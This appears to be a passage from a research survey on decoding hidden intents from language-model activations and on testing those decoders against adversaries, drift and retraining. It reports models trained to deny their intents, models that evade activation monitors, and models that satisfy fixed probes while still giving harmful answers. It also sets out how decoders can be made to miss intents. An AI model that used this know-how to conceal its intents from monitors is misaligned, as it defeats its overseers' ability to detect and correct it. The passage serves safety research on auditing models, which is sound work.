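The alternative is to change the target model. In a method called RECAP, small linear classifiers read the target model's activations while it trains and predict facts chosen in advance, such as whether a certain word appeared in the recent text. Their prediction error $\mathcal L_\phi$ joins the ordinary language-modeling loss:

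$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal L_\phi\big(h(\theta),y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the target model's weights, $\phi$ the classifiers' weights, $y$ the correct answers and $w$ the importance given to readability. The correct answers come from the text, so no private code can satisfy the classifiers. Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards, to rule out that the classifiers and the model have merely adapted to each other.

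New NLAs described the chosen facts in the made-up stories almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. Results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. With 64 chosen words, new probes could tell whether a word had appeared with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. A new verbalizer named words correctly 44% of the time, up from 6%, so most of its statements were still false even though a probe could read the right answer from the same activation. When used to check the verbalizer, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

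With 64 words, there was no detectable loss in the model's language ability, but with 512 the loss was clear. Most of the benefit vanished within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, so it has to be maintained. The benefit didn't extend to words outside the chosen set.

That last limitation matters most for hidden intents. A developer could use RECAP to keep known topics readable, but can't supply correct answers for a motive that nobody knows the model has. An outside auditor who receives a finished model can't use the method. Even for the chosen facts, RECAP shows what an activation contains, not what the model does with it. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behavior hardly changed.

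### Consensus sampling and factuality rewards

Other remedies don't change the target model. The easiest is to ask the decoder the same question several times and keep only the answers it gives consistently. Bauer and colleagues tried this with activation oracles on secret-word models. Single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers per item and required at least eight to agree, 19.4% of the items passed, and 94.3% of those were correct.

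This is a large gain for an auditor who wants reliable leads. But a missing answer becomes less informative, because the filter leaves correct answers on only about 18% of all items and discards roughly three in five of the correct answers the unfiltered oracle would have given. Checking for agreement also can't expose an error the decoder makes consistently. All the models in this test had a secret word, so the 94.3% doesn't show how often ten answers would agree on a word for a model without one. A tester should run the same filter on the matched harmless models.

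Drawing more samples helps only if correct answers are common among them. Dingeto drew five NLA descriptions at a time and had a judge with access to the truth pick the best, which reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

Better training can also reduce confabulation. The improved oracles of Bauer and colleagues initially hallucinated more, apparently because their new training questions encouraged specific answers. Further changes to the training raised a score for avoiding hallucination from 68.8% to 84.6%. Supplying activations from more positions also helped. Training the oracles directly on a judge's preferences was less successful. It was either unstable or improved some test scores while lowering others, and the judge did not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

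Bazzani and Mossing had more success rewarding NLAs for factual claims. After 500 iterations of normal training, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave each description a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The new reward was

$$R=R_{\text{reconstruction}}+\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

with $\beta$ set so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The accuracy of claims about the text improved substantially. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but its other scores held up.

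Keeping the factuality reward on throughout training had a worse result, because the NLA reduced its errors largely by leaving out detail. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's description confidently mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward from the start avoided this mistake, but its description was only "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

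A tester therefore has to measure how informative a decoder's claims are as well as how many are true. Denamganaï proposes a simple measure:

$$I(c)=-\log\mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations for which claim $c$ is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation and scores zero. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is true of one activation in a thousand scores about 10 bits. Adding up the scores of true claims would reward a decoder for being specific, provided that the tester reports its false claims alongside.

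The factuality reward also doesn't cover the claims auditors most need help with. The judge checks claims against the text and several continuations sampled from the model. It is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, such as claims about the model's inner state. A decoder could become much more accurate about Korean-language events while its statements about motives stayed as unreliable as before. To check whether those statements had improved, a tester would have to run the retrained decoder on the organisms and their harmless matches again.

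## Tests in which the model or a tester works against the decoder

The tests described so far use models that hide something from the people questioning them, but the models' training doesn't reward hiding it from a decoder. A model could become harder to decode by accident, or someone could make it so deliberately. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions from what a decoder doesn't report needs to know how easily either can happen.

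### Five levels of opposition

The opposition a decoder faces can range from none at all to a deliberate search for its failures. A good result at each level supports a different claim:

| Opposition | What happens in the test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model has an intent that it doesn't happen to mention | The decoder can report something the transcript leaves out |
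| Instructed secrecy | A prompt tells the model to keep a secret | The decoder can report a secret while the model follows an instruction to withhold it |
| Training against confession | Training teaches the model to deny its intent | The decoder doesn't depend on the model answering questions honestly |
| Accidental pressure | The model or the decoder goes through further ordinary training | The decoder still works after training of that kind |
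| A tester with full access | The tester uses the decoder's weights to search for failures | Failures are hard to find with the stated access and budget |

Instructing a model to keep a secret is a limited test because the secret is in the prompt, and the decoder may find it by text inversion. Training the model not to confess, as AuditBench did with all its models, removes the secret from the prompt but still targets only the model's answers.

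Normal development could accidentally make a model's intents harder for the decoder to detect. Suppose a developer retrains a model each time the decoder flags an intent, and stops when the flags disappear. The retraining may have removed the intent, or it may have only changed how the activations represent it. A tester can check for the second outcome by putting model organisms through the same routine and measuring whether they still act on their intents.

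The closest evidence comes from training the decoder instead of the target. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a separate activation oracle on each of their 20 secret-word models, using the same recipe and training data. On cooperative models fine-tuned only on the guessing game, oracles did worst when they had been trained on a model with the same secret, although one might expect each oracle to specialize in its own model. These oracles named the secret word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B.

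The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The information apparently reached the oracle but not its answer, since a linear probe could identify the secret from the oracle's own late-layer activations far more often than chance, and undoing the fine-tuning in some of the oracle's middle layers partly restored the word's probability.

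Nobody had trained these oracles to conceal anything. Perhaps the secret was present in all their training activations but never helped answer a training question, so they learned to ignore it. The experiment covers only five words and one small model, and the differences were smaller on the strict models. Still, it is a good reason for developers to retest a decoder after adapting it to a new model, even if they expect the adaptation to help.

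A tester with full access can look for failures that ordinary testing would almost never reveal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Such failures matter most to an auditor who concludes that something is absent because the decoder didn't mention it.

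Researchers have built models that evade activation monitors. A small preliminary study found that models can also evade an NLA verbalizer, though the models in the study may have partly lost the behavior they were supposed to hide.

A decoder that fails a white-box test can still be useful. The tester can use the decoder's weights to search for a weakness, but a model in ordinary training usually can't, so it may never find the same one. Carlini and colleagues say that a test should address the claim the developers made. A decoder can suggest useful hypotheses even if its failures mean that a lack of warnings in its output isn't evidence that the model is behaving well.

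### Rules for a white-box test

The rules for such tests come from research on adversarial robustness, which is how well machine learning systems perform when someone deliberately looks for inputs that make them fail. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, and researchers kept publishing defenses that passed their own tests but soon failed someone else's. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines in response, and most of the advice applies to decoders with little change.

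Before starting, the tester should state the access, the budget and the criterion for success. Otherwise, nobody can say what result would show that the decoder isn't robust.

Access means what the tester knows and may change. In a white-box test, the tester should know the decoder's weights, read sites, questions and filters, because a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can discover by using the system. Token positions drawn at random for each audit could qualify, but not a fixed layer that the developer hasn't disclosed.

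The budget for computing, attempts and human effort should be large, because the purpose is to find out whether failures exist, not how hard they are to find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defenses for language models using automated searches and human testers. Most of the defenses had reported failure rates near zero in their original evaluations, but under tests adapted to each defense, most failed more than 90% of the time.

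The success criterion should specify, before the test, how many answers the decoder gives, what counts as naming the intent, who judges that, and how much of its behavior a model organism must keep. Otherwise the tester can decide these things after seeing the results, which makes it easy to find a failure or explain one away.

The test also has to suit the particular decoder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how its researchers read the papers and source code of thirteen defenses to find possible weaknesses before designing their tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive test as one designed after the defense is completely specified. If a developer responds to a bad result by rewording the oracle's question or adding a consensus filter, the tester has to adapt the test to the new version and run it again.

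#### Checking that the search is strong enough

Even a small search can show that a decoder fails, but a search that finds no failure may just have been too weak. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes. If recovery is 75% after the first search and 60% after one twice as long, an even longer search might lower it further, so neither figure measures the decoder's robustness. The tester should keep increasing the budget until recovery levels off.

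Recovery can also level off because the search is stuck. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose checking the search on a system known to have failures. They keep most of a classifier unchanged but replace its final stage, so that every test image has at least one nearby image that the classifier gets wrong. They run the original search on this altered classifier. If the search misses these planted failures, its finding none in the original classifier is weak evidence that none exist. They also try random guesses, because the check is uninformative if the planted failures are easy to find by chance.

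The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger searches.

A decoder tester could do something similar by training a copy of the decoder that reliably fails on a chosen set of cases. The oracles with blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva produced would also be useful. If a search for unreadable secrets fails to reveal a "moon" oracle's difficulty with "moon", the search is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

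Testers often run several kinds of search, and the way they combine the results matters. Let $r_i(a)$ be 1 if the decoder still names the intent of model $i$ after search $a$, and 0 if the search has produced a valid failure. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each case before averaging. For $n$ models, that gives

$$R_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a r_i(a)$$

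Suppose two searches each defeat the decoder on three of ten models, and the two sets of three don't overlap. Recovery is 70% under each search alone, but worst-case recovery is 40% because the decoder withstands both searches on only four models.

### A specification for sparse autoencoders

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a good model for a specification. They wanted to know how much a sparse autoencoder's features could change when the text hardly changed. In one version of the test, the tester looks for

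$$\max_{x'}\;d_z(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_x(x,x')\le 1$$

where $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the changed text, $d_x$ is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and $d_z$ measures how little the two sets of most active features overlap. The tester may change the text but not the activations, and may change only one token. Other versions try to make the features resemble those of an unrelated text, or to switch one particular feature on or off.

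In most versions, a one-token change could substantially alter the features. To check whether the model's own activations had changed as much, the researchers trained linear probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a news headline was about business. After the changes, the probes missed the property more often by at most 4.5 percentage points across three models and four datasets. This suggests that the sparse autoencoder's features were much less stable than the model's activations.

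However, the probes checked only one broad property per dataset, while the features cover many details. Replacing a word can change the meaning of a sentence, so some features ought to change. In a second control, a language model replaced single words with synonyms without trying to cause a failure, and this alone reduced the overlap between features by about 30%. Testers should compare any damage done by a deliberate search with this ordinary instability.

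In one version, the search consistently failed to switch on the features that were least active for a text, probably because many of them were dead, meaning that no input activates them. This result is not evidence of robustness. The researchers also acknowledge that they had one graphics processor and would probably have found more failures with a larger computing budget.

A decoder test can keep most of this specification but replace feature overlap with recovery of the intent. The one-token limit matters less. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, the size of a change doesn't matter as long as the program still does its damage. Likewise, a tester may rewrite a conversation completely if the model still acts on its hidden intent.

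### Why decoders can look more robust than they are

An image classifier outputs a label and scores, which makes failures easy to define and measure. A decoder outputs free text, usually by sampling, and a judge then decides whether the text names the intent. Sampling and judging can each hide the effect of a search.

A hit-or-miss score on the text can't show whether a search is getting closer to a failure, because the decoder may have become much less certain about "moon" while still writing the word. Li, Srinivas and colleagues had a similar difficulty with features that are either on or off. They guided the search with a smoother score but still counted success by the original measure. A decoder tester should do the same, so that progress on the substitute score isn't counted as a failure of the decoder.

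Searching over text is also hard. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't make the small continuous adjustments that work on images. People still found better failures than automated methods did. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that existing automated searches therefore overestimate the robustness of language models. A decoder may withstand one of these searches only because the search is poor.

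Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token. This can hide a drop in the probability of the right answer. If a search lowers the probability of "moon" from 95% to 51%, a greedy decoder would still answer "moon" every time, but one that samples would miss it almost half the time. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that greedy decoding can make safety results look better than they would be in use. They recommend sampling several responses under realistic conditions and judging each one separately.

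Repeated sampling can hide a problem as well. If an audit draws ten answers and counts a success when any of them names the intent, recovery is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one answer names it, assuming the answers are independent. A search that lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3 has made the decoder far less reliable, but recovery remains at 97%. The tester should report both figures, along with how many wrong intents appeared among the ten answers.

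Randomness can also cause a search to fail when it would otherwise work. Carlini and colleagues recommend first holding the random choices constant. If the search still fails, the problem is probably in the search itself. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness and measure how much protection it provides.

If the judge is so lenient that it accepts any reference to secrecy, the output "the model is withholding something" counts as a success for every secret-word model, and no search for failures will appear to work. Rando and colleagues describe a related problem: a defense that includes a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same failures the judge misses. The same could happen if one language model both filters a decoder's answers and scores them.

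Judges also make the opposite mistake and mark correct outputs as misses. If a judge does this to 2% of correct outputs, a tester who tries 100 inputs has an 87% chance of getting at least one false failure, even when the decoder answers correctly every time. A search that keeps the worst result will select these errors.

A tester also cannot assume that a judge's error rate stays the same. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25% for some kinds of attack and 24% for some models. They recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new method. For a decoder, the sample should include outputs from before and after the search, since the change may affect how the decoder phrases a correct answer.

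### What counts as a valid failure

If a test removes the intent a decoder is meant to find, the decoder hasn't failed by missing it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out comparable conditions for tests of malware detectors. The tester must say which changes are allowed and use automated tests to check that the program still does what it did before. The changed program must also look realistic to a person and survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code.

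The first condition for testing decoders this way is that the model organism keeps its behavior after the tester changes it. The tester should run the same scenarios before and after the change and judge retention by a threshold chosen in advance. Whoever scores the behavior shouldn't know whether the decoder succeeded. If a model no longer gives hints about the moon, it may no longer represent the word, and the decoder would then be correct not to report it.

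An independent probe can help check whether the intent is still represented at the read site, since behavior alone doesn't show this. A model might repeat memorized hints about the moon without representing the word there, or represent it only in other layers. Denamganaï cites an earlier decoder, built by Chalnev, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the decoder did, so a probe may find information that a decoder misses.

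The tester should train the probe after the model has changed and leave it out of the search. Otherwise, the search might produce activations that mislead the probe as well as the decoder. As with any probe, the tester should train and test it on different models. The probe also needs a low false-positive rate on models without the intent, and even then a negative result doesn't establish that a model lacks the intent.

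A valid failure must also involve activations that real inputs could produce. Editing an activation directly easily changes a decoder's output, but the activations in an audit all come from text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a vector to a model's activations almost surely produces a state that no prompt can reproduce exactly.

The proof works because a model can accept only a countable number of prompts, while activations lie in a continuous space. An arbitrary shift will therefore almost surely miss every activation that a prompt can produce. The result also covers vectors computed from the average difference between two sets of prompts, a common way to represent a concept. A tester could choose a vector that makes one activation match a natural one, but the match would almost surely disappear at the next token. Mishra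 and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models and found none that came close.

A tester doesn't need an exact match. A decoder will usually treat two very similar activations alike, so a failure on an edited activation could point to a real weakness on similar natural ones. The tester still has to find text that causes the failure before counting it. The same caution applies to tests that add a concept vector and check whether the decoder mentions the concept, because a miss may not carry over to natural activations. Retrained model organisms avoid this problem if the tester runs them on ordinary text and doesn't edit their activations.

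### An example with 20 models

Suppose a tester has 20 model organisms, each with a different hidden intent, and the decoder identifies 17 of the intents. The tester changes all 20 models to resist the decoder, and the decoder then identifies only 6. Reporting this as a drop in the decoder's success rate from 85% to 30% would be misleading because it attributes every miss to the decoder.

The tester next checks behavior and excludes six models that no longer act on their intents, leaving 14. An independent probe finds the intent at the read site in 11 of the 14, and the decoder names it in 5 of those 11. We also assume that the decoder named all 14 intents before the change, so all of its misses are new.

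| Behavior kept? | Probe finds the intent? | Decoder names it? | Models | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Success |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 | Decoder failure |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | Undetermined |
| No | Not needed | In one case | 6 | Excluded |

Six of the misses are therefore failures of the decoder. In three other models, the intent may have moved to another layer, or both the decoder and the probe may have missed it. Probing other layers could help distinguish these explanations. The decoder's sixth success was on an excluded model, which may have kept some trace of the intent after it stopped acting on it.

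The pressure against the decoder might not have caused all six failures, since any further training can alter a model's activations. To check, the tester could train another copy of each model by the same amount without that pressure. If the decoder missed four of the same 11 intents in those copies, most of the failures would be accidental.

A developer trying to improve the decoder should look at its 5 successes out of 11, because a probe has confirmed that the information was available in those 11 cases. An auditor has more reason to care about 5 out of 14, because all 14 models still act on their hidden intents. The auditor would miss nine of them, whether the fault lay in the decoder or in the choice of read site.

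## Retraining the decoder and testing it again

In the example with 20 models, the decoder missed six intents that a probe could still find. Its developer would probably retrain it on those six models, and the new version might name all six intents. But a tester who searched again using the new weights might find six different failures. A decoder that passes can also fail later, because developers keep training the models it reads, and the next version of a model may represent the same intent differently.

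One round of testing covers only one version of a decoder and one set of models. An auditor also needs to know whether new failures keep turning up as the decoder improves, and how much effort it takes to find or fix them. Nobody seems to have published a full sequence of rounds for an activation decoder, but researchers have tried most of the individual steps on probes, oracles and NLAs.

### One round, step by step

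Each round needs a new batch of model organisms with intents of their own, along with matched harmless models.

1. Freeze the decoder, including its read sites, questions, filters and judge, so that every result in the round belongs to the same system.
2. Test it on the new batch. The tester measures recovery and false positives on the models as they are, changes copies of them to resist the decoder within an agreed budget, and measures both again. Only valid failures count, meaning that the model still acts on its intent and an independent probe still finds it.
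3. Split the changed models by intent. The developer gets one half for retraining, and the tester keeps the other half hidden.
4. Retrain the decoder on the failures in the developer's half, mixed with its earlier training data and with harmless models.
5. Test the retrained decoder on the hidden half, on intents that have appeared in no earlier round, and on the intents that the previous version could read.
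6. Freeze the retrained decoder and begin the next round with a new search against its weights.

Without the split in step 3, a decoder that had merely learned to output "moon" more often would seem to have improved. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used a similar split of 20 secret words, with six for training an NLA, seven for choosing the settings and the best checkpoint, and seven for the final score. Step 4 includes harmless models because a decoder retrained only on guilty models could learn to label every fine-tuned model guilty.

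Retraining also needs labels that are still true. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behavior while that behavior was changing. At every training step, the researchers rewrote the training labels so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behavior. The model's explanations followed its current behavior when at least 70% of the labels matched, and became inaccurate when 60% or fewer did. The threshold may be different for a separate decoder. But a tester who changes a model in step 2 may also change its intent, so somebody has to check its behavior again before labelling its activations with the old intent.

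Both sides should record their compute, how many models they trained, how many decoder outputs they examined, and their hours of human work. If recovery falls from 70% to 50% in a round where the tester's resources quadrupled, the decoder may be no weaker than before. Retraining can also take a lot of compute. Each oracle took Bersia and Gaintseva about 18 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so their 20 specialized oracles and one standard oracle would have taken roughly 380 hours.

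#### A decoder that stays out of training

The tester should also hold out one independently trained decoder. The search for failures must not use it, and the developer must not retrain it or use it to choose between versions of the main decoder. If the main decoder starts to miss intents that the independent one still identifies, the problem is specific to the main decoder.

This kind of test has a precedent in work on probes. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to prefer responses that a probe rated as less toxic. They then measured toxicity with the probe used in training (AUC 0.98), two held-out probes (0.94) and two new probes fitted to the changed model (0.93). In another run, a text classifier chose the preferred responses instead of a probe. The held-out probes then scored 0.87, and the new ones only 0.77.

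The model therefore became hardest to read when nobody was training it against a probe. This is a good reason to compare every changed model with a copy given the same amount of ordinary training. However, the result comes from a single run of a very small model, and Wehner and Fritz call their measurements noisy.

Their held-out probes differed from the training probe only in the data they had learned from. A second oracle made with the same recipe would be independent in the same limited way and might share the first one's weaknesses. If the main decoder is an oracle, an NLA would be a better second decoder.

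### Reading the results across rounds

Let $R(D_k,M_j)$ be the recovery of decoder version $D_k$ on the models that the tester changed in round $j$. $D_0$ is the original decoder and $M_0$ the unchanged models. After three rounds of testing, with retraining between them, the results might look like this:

| Decoder | Unchanged models | Changed in round 1 | Changed in round 2 | Changed in round 3 |
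|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 40% | | |
| Retrained once | 84% | 78% | 55% | |
| Retrained twice | 82% | 70% | 77% | 66% |

The first retraining raises recovery on the round 1 models from 40% to 78%. A developer who stopped there could report that the decoder had almost fully recovered. Once the tester adapts to the new version, recovery drops to 55%. The share of the improvement that survives is

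$$\frac{R(D_1,M_2)-R(D_0,M_1)}{R(D_1,M_1)-R(D_0,M_1)}=\frac{55-40}{78-40}\approx 0.39$$

For the second retraining, the same calculation gives 0.5. Recovery after the tester adapts rises from 40% to 55% to 66%, so failures are getting harder to find if the tester's budget stayed the same. But after the second retraining, the decoder does 8 points worse on the round 1 models, and a tester who looked only at the newest batch would miss this drop.

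These comparisons assume that the batches are equally difficult. To check, the tester can run the original decoder on the unchanged models in every batch. If it recovers 85% of the first batch and 95% of the third, the third batch was easier, which accounts for some of the apparent progress.

Other patterns would lead to different conclusions:

| Trend over several rounds | What it probably means |
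|---|---|
| The tester can defeat the decoder only by removing the intended behavior | The decoder is robust to this kind of search at this budget |
| Recovery rises after each retraining and falls to the same low level after each search | Retraining fixes particular failures and leaves the underlying weakness |
| Recovery and false positives rise together | The decoder is accusing models more readily, and may be reading them no better |
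| Recovery rises on new intents and falls on old ones | Retraining is replacing earlier abilities |
| The main decoder gets worse and the independent one does not | The failures are specific to the main decoder |
| Both decoders get worse, but a new probe finds the intent | The activations still contain the intent, and both decoders miss it |
| Both decoders and new probes fail, but the behavior remains | The intent may be at another read site or in a form that none of these tools can read |

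The developer and the tester should agree on stopping rules before the first round, and the tester should always go last. Otherwise the developer can stop just after retraining, when the score is highest.

The simplest stopping rule is an agreed limit on compute. The test can end earlier if the decoder has clearly failed to meet the claim made for it. If the claim requires 90% recovery and two retrainings have brought the adapted score only to 66%, the auditor can stop, though further rounds may help the developer. The test should end early with a favorable verdict only if recovery stays above the required level for several rounds, including one in which the tester's budget doubles, without an unacceptable rise in false positives or loss of old intents.

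A developer can use a probe to judge when further retraining is unlikely to help. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained on one narrow task could usually match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. If a decoder already names every intent that a new probe can find at the read site, the developer would do better to try another read site.

### When the target model drifts

A probe or decoder can stop working although nobody is trying to defeat it. When Dingeto continued training a small target model, probes fitted to its earlier version fell almost to the level of guessing within 1,500 steps. The information was still there in a different arrangement. Dingeto ran the old and new versions on the same text, collected pairs of activations, and fitted a map from one version to the other:

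$$\tilde h = A\,h_{\text{new}}+b$$

The old probe worked again in all nine cases when given activations matched up this way. Fitting the map required no labels. Rotating the activations repaired about half of the damage, and repairing the rest also required some stretching.

Realignment can't help if training has removed the information. In a separate experiment, Dingeto trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. Old probes failed, and so did new ones fitted to the changed model, which suggests the information was gone. When a decoder fails after the target model is updated, fitting a new probe is a sensible first check. If the new probe succeeds, realigning or retraining the decoder may work.

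In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested routine updates on two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts mixed with similar safe ones. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely caused a large drop in AUC (at least 0.05) in only 1% to 3% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

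The damage depended heavily on what the probe was for. Across all the updates, 57% of the tests on personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% of those on unsafe prompts. So a decoder that can still read one kind of intent after an update may no longer be able to read another.

Realignment repaired all 111 damaged cases Duan tried it on. The resulting advice is to test monitors again after any fine-tuning, realign those that have deteriorated, and retrain with labels only if realignment fails. This order saves work, but both studies realigned probes, which detect one property. A language decoder uses much more of the activation and may be more sensitive to errors in the map.

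Realignment could also hide the intents a tester is looking for, because the map makes the new model's activations resemble those of a version that may not have had them. Narrow fine-tuning often adds a nearly constant signal to the activations, and $b$ could subtract it. A tester should confirm on model organisms that a realigned decoder can still name intents the old version did not have.

### Retraining that makes a decoder worse

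A developer whose oracle fails on a secret-keeping model might train a new oracle on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found that this can backfire by creating blind spots. The standard oracle gave the exact secret word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on a model with the same secret gave it only 35% of the time. Counting close associates of the word as correct raised these figures to 99% and 51%, so the specialized oracles were not just choosing synonyms.

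A probe could still find the word inside these oracles, so they had extracted it but did not output it. To locate the failure, the researchers applied the oracle's output layer to its activations at successive layers. The word's rank was close to normal in the early layers but got much worse in the later ones. Undoing the fine-tuning helped most consistently in layers 18 to 23 and did not help in the early layers. The problem therefore seems to arise where the oracle turns the extracted information into an answer.

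The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word. An auditor could not have spotted the blind spot by looking for hesitant answers.

Nobody knows how common such blind spots are, but they justify keeping the old decoder after retraining and running both. The blind spots may have arisen because none of the training questions were about the secret. A developer who retrains on failures should therefore include questions whose correct answer is the hidden intent, and use models with many different intents.

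Some scores fell late in NLA training, which suggests that even ordinary further training can make a decoder lose some of its abilities. Bazzani and Mossing averaged their results over 12 training runs, three for each of four designs. After the first 100 iterations, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts added to the activations, but their score for guessing a blogger's age stayed flat.

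Two scores declined. One measured whether the NLA's descriptions revealed when a book was written. The other came from math problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer immediately with just a number, so any working happened inside the model. A judge checked whether the NLA's description of the position just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula.

A developer tracking only reconstruction or secret words would have had no reason to stop training, so Bazzani and Mossing recommend evaluating NLAs on a wide range of tasks. In a multi-round test, the developer should save several versions during each retraining and choose among them by testing them on development models with varied intents.

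### Decoders that carry over to changed models

Retraining is not always necessary. Torrielli and colleagues applied the released NLAs to secret-word models and could identify the secrets without any further training. Training a separate NLA for each new fine-tuned version would have taken more resources than the audit itself.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports how well the same released NLAs reconstruct the activations of fine-tuned models. On 20 secret-word versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the fraction of variance explained was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than on the original model. It changed little for the two Gemma models and fell for Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the guessing game and by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens,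 mostly code.

The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{\text{MSE}(h_{\text{tuned}},h_{\text{original}})}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts, and all activations are first rescaled to the same length. On prompts about the game, the median shift was 0.72 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen. Shift is only a rough guide, since Gemma 3 27B had a shift of 0.52 but lost less than 0.05 of explained variance. A large shift is a reason to test the decoder again, but the decoder may be unable to read a particular intent even after a small shift.

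The same researchers then retrained NLAs to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original's on the same text. They kept the usual reward for reconstruction and added a bonus if the description contained the secret word. They included word analogies in the training data to preserve the NLA's more general abilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven models whose secrets had not appeared in training. Descriptions of one model rarely mentioned another model's secret, so the NLA had not simply learned to list likely words.

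Gemma 3 12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and its score fell by 11.9 percentage points at one token position. On the models used to choose a checkpoint, its recovery peaked between the first and second passes through the training data and then declined, so longer training would have produced a worse decoder.

The Qwen NLA also became less likely to use words such as "hint" and "secret", which suggest that the model is concealing something. The share of descriptions with such words fell by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at the position with the largest drop. The NLA seems to have shifted from describing concealment to naming the secret itself. This is an improvement when the tester already knows there is a secret word, but in a real audit, a sign that the model was concealing something might be more useful.

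Bersia and Gaintseva also trained decoders on models with secrets but found blind spots, perhaps because their training rewarded different things. The NLA received a bonus for naming six different secrets, while each specialized oracle was trained on a model with a single secret, and none of its training questions were about that secret. But the studies also used different decoders and inputs, so this explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could train one oracle on several secret-word models with questions about the secrets, train another on the same models without those questions, and compare them on new words.

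### Which studies had an opponent that adapted

Nobody trained a target model to resist the decoder in the studies by Bersia and Gaintseva, Bazzani and Mossing, and Torrielli and colleagues, or in the work on activation differences. The drift that Duan and Dingeto measured came from ordinary training. Dingeto did test an adversary who could edit an NLA's descriptions, but not the model, to hide false claims from the reconstruction score. A probe on a model trained with RECAP still ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.95. The evidence that decoders still work on fine-tuned models therefore comes from models that were not trained to resist them.

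*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closest to a contest in which both sides adapt. The researchers used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty as a training signal. Models trained against fixed probes learned to satisfy them while still giving harmful answers. Harmful answers became much less common when the researchers updated the probes after each change to the model. Qwen3-14B also became more honest under pressure. Its score on a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on probe design.

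New probes could still detect both properties afterwards, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. This is encouraging, but the researchers fitted and scored these probes on stored examples from the same datasets, and the models that had learned to avoid harmful answers often produced garbled text instead.

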